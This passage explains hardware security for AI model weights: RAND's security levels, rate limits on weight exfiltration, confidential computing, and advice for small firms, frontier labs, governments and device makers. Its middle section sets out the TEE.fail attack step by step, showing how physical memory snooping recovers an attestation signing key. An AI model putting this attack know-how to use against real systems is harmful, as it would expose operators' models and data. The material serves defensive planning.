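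At SL5, the company may use only hardware it develops itself or hardware recommended by highly reliable sources, such as national security agencies. Engineers must also formally verify the parts that protect the weights, which means proving mathematically that the design meets its specification. Such a proof can rule out many design errors but does not cover changes a foundry makes afterwards.

One SL4 measure works against both software and hardware attacks. RAND suggests connecting the protected machines through cables or other hardware so slow that no more than about 5% of the weights' size can leave in a year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes per second. Copying the model would take 20 years, or five if the thief first compressed the weights from 16 bits each to 4. The limit applies whether the thief uses a stolen password or a trojan, so the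 company can benefit from it without knowing how likely a trojan is.

The limit of 3.2 kilobytes per second is hard to combine with a public chatbot, because it allows only about 16 answers at a time if each uses 200 bytes per second. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits work and whether companies could tolerate them. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that mainly uses its best models internally for AI research, which suits the limit better. The laboratory could process the models' output inside the protected area and send out only the results.

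RAND's security levels cover only the theft of weights. A company that reached SL5 could still lose training time to faulty GPUs or run a model corrupted by a trojan, so the levels are not a complete list of priorities.

### What has changed since 2024

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

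SL5 is still some years away, but the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is preparing for it. The group has about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from leading AI laboratories. Its draft standard of March 2026 focuses mainly on measures that take years to prepare. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort in the United States with the same goal.

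Laboratories do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few had started on SL4. This is one specialist's impression, but it suggests that most leading laboratories still had basic work to do.

The hardware has improved less than the plans. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, as the next step, but the GPU version was not ready for production in mid-2024. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell accelerators offer it, but Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell relies on the host processor to isolate memory and verify code. They want the accelerator to control both, so that a compromised host could not read the weights.

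The draft standard also asks buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They should check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests can find a missing or broken feature, but probably not a trojan with a rare trigger.

### Where attestation stops working

Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that encrypts its data in memory and keeps out even the machine's administrator. Attestation gives a remote customer a signed report that the TEE is genuine and is running the right program. The customer has to trust the key that signs the report, and in October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access could steal such a key.

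Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe the attack on Intel's server processors:

1. The attacker puts a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot, and records the encrypted data that passes through.
2. The attacker changes the operating system so that the data of interest goes to that module. This is necessary because the processor spreads its data over at least eight modules, and the equipment can watch only one channel.
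3. The processor signs an attestation report. It splits a secret number into short pieces and looks up each piece in a table it has just filled.
4. The attacker recognises the table entries in their encrypted form, which reveals the secret number and then the signing key.

The last step works because the encryption is deterministic, so repeated data can appear as repeated encrypted text. Suppose the processor fills a table with entries for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker sees them in memory as K, R, B and T. If the processor then looks up R, T and K, the attacker learns that the secret pieces are 1, 3 and 0 without decrypting anything.

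The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The Intel machine they attacked was fully up to date. With the stolen key, they could sign false reports for any computer. They also passed off a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another machine as their own, and then ran GPU work without any of the promised protection. They did not need to break into the GPU to do this.

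Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack on secure enclaves that takes three minutes and requires both physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. An ordinary internet attacker cannot carry it out, but a dishonest data-centre operator could meet both conditions. A laboratory that guards its own building therefore has much less to fear from it than a customer who relies on attestation to avoid trusting the building's owner.

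Intel (2025) replied that its protection is still not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD takes the same position, and the researchers also broke the protection on its Zen 5 processors. Customers can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from particular processors they know are in secure buildings. A location check based on signal delay would be too coarse to confirm that a processor is in such a building.

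### What each control buys

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Most accidental bit flips and simple Rowhammer attacks | Wrong arithmetic; several flips in one block, as GPUThor showed | On an A6000, up to 10% of speed in some work and 6.25% of memory |
| Memory isolation, such as an IOMMU | Devices that read or change memory outside their permitted area | Bugs in trusted drivers; trojans in the isolating chip itself | Configuration and testing, and possibly some speed |
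| Signed firmware and attestation | Firmware from strangers; unexpected versions | Malicious firmware that the maker signs; physical attacks such as TEE.fail | Staff to check results; dependence on the maker's keys |
| Recomputation on another maker's chips | Errors that affect one maker's chips, if they occur in the checked work | Theft; rare triggers; bugs in software that both systems use | The repeated work, plus a second version of the software |
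| Mixed suppliers | The loss of every machine through one supplier | Theft through either supplier; a foundry that both use | Two sets of software, spare parts and skills |
| Single-tenant machines | Rowhammer and container escapes by other customers | Stolen passwords, malicious packages and a dishonest provider | Capacity that nobody else can use when it is idle |

For an operator who already owns suitable machines, error-correcting memory and memory isolation are usually the cheapest controls to start with, because they may need only a change of settings. Repeating some of the work on another maker's chips can also be fairly cheap. Repeating 1% of it adds about 1% to the computing bill if those chips cost the same to run. However, spot checks rarely catch rare errors, and a careful attacker could make changes small enough to pass as rounding differences between the two makers' chips.

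Mixing suppliers can make theft more likely. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that any given accelerator maker has built in a backdoor that leaks weights. If a laboratory loads its model onto chips from two makers, the chance that at least one maker's chips can leak the weights is about 1 in 500, twice the risk with one maker. In return, no single maker could shut down the whole fleet.

The result is very different when data must pass through two protective devices in a row. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Accelerators can't protect each other this way, because each needs the weights in usable form. According to the official guidance behind the standard, variety also adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes.

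### Four decisions

**A small firm that rents GPUs** should start by securing its accounts. A firm with 20 employees and a customer-service model on eight rented GPUs, for example, should require a second login step, remove old keys and keep its software up to date. If anyone can download the model, RAND sees no value in protecting the firm's copy, so the customers' data matters more than the weights.

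The firm should then ask the cloud company whether other customers share the machines, whether error correction is on, and who updates the firmware. A single-tenant machine may be worth the extra price if the shared card is vulnerable to Rowhammer. The firm shouldn't pay for chip inspections, because it has no chips to take apart and could probably switch to another type of GPU within days if one turned out to be bad.

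**A frontier laboratory** should also put most of its first money into software and staff, but it cannot postpone hardware security. RAND generally recommends completing one security level before paying for the next. It makes an exception for measures that take a long time to put in place when a company will need several levels within a few years, as a leading laboratory will.

The laboratory should therefore patch faster and let fewer people access the weights, while also starting to negotiate with chip makers about features for future accelerators. RAND expects a laboratory to have at least two dozen security staff at SL3, or 5% of its workforce if that is more, and about 100 at SL4. Hiring them also takes time. The laboratory should also check for silent errors, which ByteDance did with little overhead.

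A company does not have to protect everything equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that it could choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research ideas if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

A government that uses foreign-designed accelerators may need to defend against its hardware supplier first. This applies most clearly to a defence ministry whose chips come from a possible enemy. Faster patching, the right first step for most companies, could make matters worse here because the suspected designer signs the updates. Attestation also depends on that designer.

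The ministry should first cut the machines off from outside networks. It can then delay updates more safely, because few attackers can reach the unpatched flaws. A chip could still shut down on a fixed date, so the ministry also needs to be able to run its essential work on other chips, and should test this regularly. For the most sensitive work, it may be better to accept slower chips from a trusted source.

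Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend independent checks of the hardware supply chain at their fourth level and separate purchasing channels at their fifth, which reduce the chance that one compromised supplier reaches every project. A tax office using chips from a close ally has much less reason to pay for these measures, and should normally defend against threats in the same order as a company.

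A maker of devices with third-party chips has to make its most important decisions before the first sale. Suppose it sells 100,000 cameras that recognise people. Fixing a flaw in updatable firmware might cost $1 per camera, or $100,000 in total. If the flaw is in permanent boot code, replacing the cameras at $200 each would cost $20 million. The maker's first priority should therefore be a chip with little permanent code and a secure way to install signed updates.

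The maker also has to assume that attackers will buy the camera and open it. The lesson of TEE.fail therefore applies more strongly here than in a data centre, where guards can restrict physical access. Each camera should have its own secret key, so that an attacker who extracts one cannot impersonate the other 99,999 cameras. Before choosing a supplier, the maker should compare the chip's outputs with those of a software copy of the model on many inputs. This check is especially important if the chip supplier receives the model to build a custom accelerator, as in the HAMLOCK attack.

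### Signs that the priorities are wrong

An operator should reconsider its order of priorities if any of these apply:

- It pays for chip imaging while its servers run unpatched firmware. An attacker could use the firmware flaw today, and a perfect picture of the chip would not reveal it.
- It worries about foreign chips, but its management controllers are reachable from the office network or the internet.
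- It has bought cards with error correction and servers with an IOMMU, but nobody has checked whether they are on.
- It accepts attestation from a machine without knowing who can physically open that machine.
- It uses two chip makers to avoid depending on one, but the same administrator account controls both fleets.
- It can say how long a software patch takes but has never asked how long it would take to replace its accelerators.
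- It has already made software attacks very difficult, yet every new security budget still goes to software.
- It plans to ask for better hardware protection only when its models become valuable enough to need it, although the chips it will use then may already be past tapeout.
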